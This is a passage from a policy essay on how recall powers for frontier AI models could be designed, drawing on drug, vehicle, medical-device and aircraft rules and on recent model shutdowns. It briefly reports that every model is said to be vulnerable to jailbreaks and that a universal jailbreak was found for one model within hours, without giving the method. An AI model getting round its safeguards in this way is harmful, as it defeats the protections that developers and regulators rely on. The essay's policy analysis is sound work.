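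The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, comes closer. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. A test result could help establish the risk, but officials would still have to show that it was imminent.

The best template for reassessment is the FDA's power to order a study of a drug already on sale, which it can use without new injuries. But a drug trial can measure the harm itself, as Merck's trial of Vioxx did by counting heart attacks, while a hacking test is only a proxy for attacks on real hospitals. Someone has to decide how much danger a score implies, and that work has barely begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI and found that the measurement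 methods, thresholds and assessor institutions the framework depended on were mostly still missing.

### Repairs that don't stay repaired

Over-the-air vehicle fixes are the obvious precedent for patching AI models, and a hosted model is even easier to patch than a car. But people keep trying to defeat a model's safeguards after a patch, which doesn't happen after a carmaker fixes the software that detects an open hood. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that every model is fundamentally vulnerable to jailbreaks and reports that AISI found a universal one for GPT-5.5 in just six hours.

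NHTSA's completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that have been repaired, would be useless for AI models because a developer could patch its own servers and report 100% on the first day. The FDA's restricted-use programmes for risky drugs are a better guide because they require repeated checks on whether the programme is meeting its safety goals. However, a classifier would need its first check within weeks instead of 18 months.

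For model updates, the closest rule is the FDA's advance approval of planned changes to medical software. A regulator could agree to let a developer release an update without a new review if the updated model scores below 35 on a fixed set of hacking tasks, using the best public scaffold. Such a plan wouldn't cover a scaffold that outsiders invent later, but it could include a response that device plans don't need, such as a promise to reroute hacking requests within 24 hours if any public scaffold raises the model's score above 50.

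Medical device regulation has its own weakness after release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that once the FDA authorises a device, accountability rests largely on the manufacturer's own reports. The agency had also lost about 15% of its staff. It had authorised no device based on generative AI, so the regime has not yet been tested on a system like a frontier model.

### Speed, and users with nothing to switch to

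A carmaker can contest a recall before it has to act. An AI rule may need to make the developer act first and contest later, because an attacker can exploit a scaffold the day it is published. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a California government report in November 2026 proposed shutdown orders that would take effect immediately and that developers could then challenge in court.

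Aviation is a better template for this than cars. *Certified Safe* cites the US aviation regulator's decision in early 2024 to ground Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft until they could be inspected. Officials didn't have to prove that every plane was faulty, and it was clear what would end the grounding. No inspection can clear an AI model as conclusively, but a suspension could still end when the developer finishes a specified set of tests.

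Fast action also means that a mistake reaches every user at once, whereas most owners of a recalled car keep driving until their appointment. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 in June, many of the allied governments that lost access were already relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems, according to a former White House adviser cited in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). The Kill Switch bill addresses this problem by letting officials require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. AI rules could also copy the limit on removing medical devices from hospitals when removal would be riskier than leaving them in use.

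| Feature | Closest existing rule | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for action | A drug "not shown to be safe" | The US never approved the model in the first place |
| Danger to strangers | Emissions recalls | An attacker won't accept payment for a repair |
| Reassessment | Post-approval drug studies | A test score only stands in for harm |
| Patches | Over-the-air vehicle fixes | Installing a patch doesn't show that it holds |
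| Updates | Pre-agreed device changes | Outsiders' scaffolds aren't part of the plan |
| Emergency suspension | Aircraft groundings | No inspection can fully clear a model |
| Dependent users | Limits on removing devices from hospitals | The developer may not know who depends on the model |
| Published weights | None | Anyone can copy the product |

### Open weights

Recalls are harder to apply to AI models than to cars, because people who have downloaded a model can copy it for free and give it to others. The Kill Switch bill doesn't address this problem, since it covers companies that run a model and sell access to it. California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

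thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risk. This is right about a law that allows everything. A law could leave most open models alone and require tests before publication for the few most capable, but then it would be controlling release, as drug approval does, because a recall afterwards would achieve too little.

### The critics and their answers

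The Cato Institute expects that a government body vetting AI models would end up captured by industry, politicised and legally unpredictable. It thinks officials would punish companies they dislike, which worries it especially because AI models can produce expressive content. Cato objects to requiring approval before release, but *Certified Safe*, which favours approval, argues that a regulator able to force recalls would also control releases in practice.

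A power to recall AI models does not always amount to a power to approve them. NHTSA can order recalls, but carmakers launch new cars without its approval. Whether a recall power becomes an approval power depends largely on how much evidence a recall requires. If a regulator could recall an AI model on thin evidence, it could block a release by threatening to recall the model the next day.

Many critics of the June order against Fable 5 want better rules for issuing such orders. Gold (2026) reports in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, accepted that national security requires discretion but was struck by "the absence of any meaningful process". Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that officials negotiated Anthropic's promises in private, leaving the next company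 without guidance. It calls for Congress to legislate so that the process would also bind later administrations.

A separate worry is that regulation slows innovation. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that critics have made this charge against approval rules, and that compliance could overwhelm small firms. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that most recalls are voluntary and that the mere existence of recall power makes companies test more carefully. It also argues that a recall regime would set a minimum safety standard, so careful companies would no longer lose customers to careless ones. The Brookings piece is about companion chatbots and children, but its point about competition applies at least as well to tests of hacking ability. Its claim about voluntary recalls is harder to apply here, because a carmaker rarely gains customers by leaving a defect in place, whereas some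 of a model's customers will pay for the dangerous ability.

Critics who say regulators lack expertise are largely right for now. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes that criticism of a bill that would authorise emergency orders. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small to assess models systematically. It proposes funding CAISI properly and making vetting compulsory, as it says the United States does for cars and medicines. Third Way is wrong about cars, which manufacturers certify themselves, but a regulator with recall powers does need staff who can rerun a test.

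Critics also fear constant recalls, since every model can be jailbroken in some way. CNAS accepts this but concludes that governments should judge how dangerous each jailbreak is and match the response to it. Vehicle law supports this approach, because most recalls leave the car on the road until a dealer fixes it. The fear of constant recalls would be justified if a rule's only remedy were withdrawal.

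### What an AI recall rule would need to specify

A workable rule would have to settle at least the following points, some of which current proposals already cover.

1. *Which models and companies it covers.* The Kill Switch bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. A rule should also bind cloud partners that hold copies, or the developer's compliance may not be enough.

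2. *What starts the process.* The trigger should be credible evidence that the developer's case for release has failed, including a test result with no victims. A safety margin would filter out small changes in score.

3. *Who checks the evidence.* CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants and test other companies' models. The same team could do this for a new scaffold. California's report would have licensed outside verifiers assess models continuously and give regulators their findings unredacted.

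4. *How much proof each measure needs.* California proposes "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control, and the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. Shorter and narrower measures should need less proof.

5. *How fast everyone must act.* The Kill Switch bill allows 15 days to report an incident. California's report would allow 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent. An emergency order should take effect at once and expire unless officials publish their reasons and renew it.

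6. *What happens to users.* The developer should notify them, keep a tested fallback ready, and say in advance which services, such as hospitals, may keep access while it moves them.

7. *What ends the recall.* New testers should try to reach the capability by any method, with the patch in place, and repeat the attempt some weeks later. California would also require officials to lift an order once the imminent danger has passed, then investigate what went wrong.

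8. *What a developer must do before publishing weights.* The rule should require worst-case tests, a margin for later scaffolds, and early warning for defenders. It should also name the hosting companies that must stop serving a model if those tests turn out to have been wrong.
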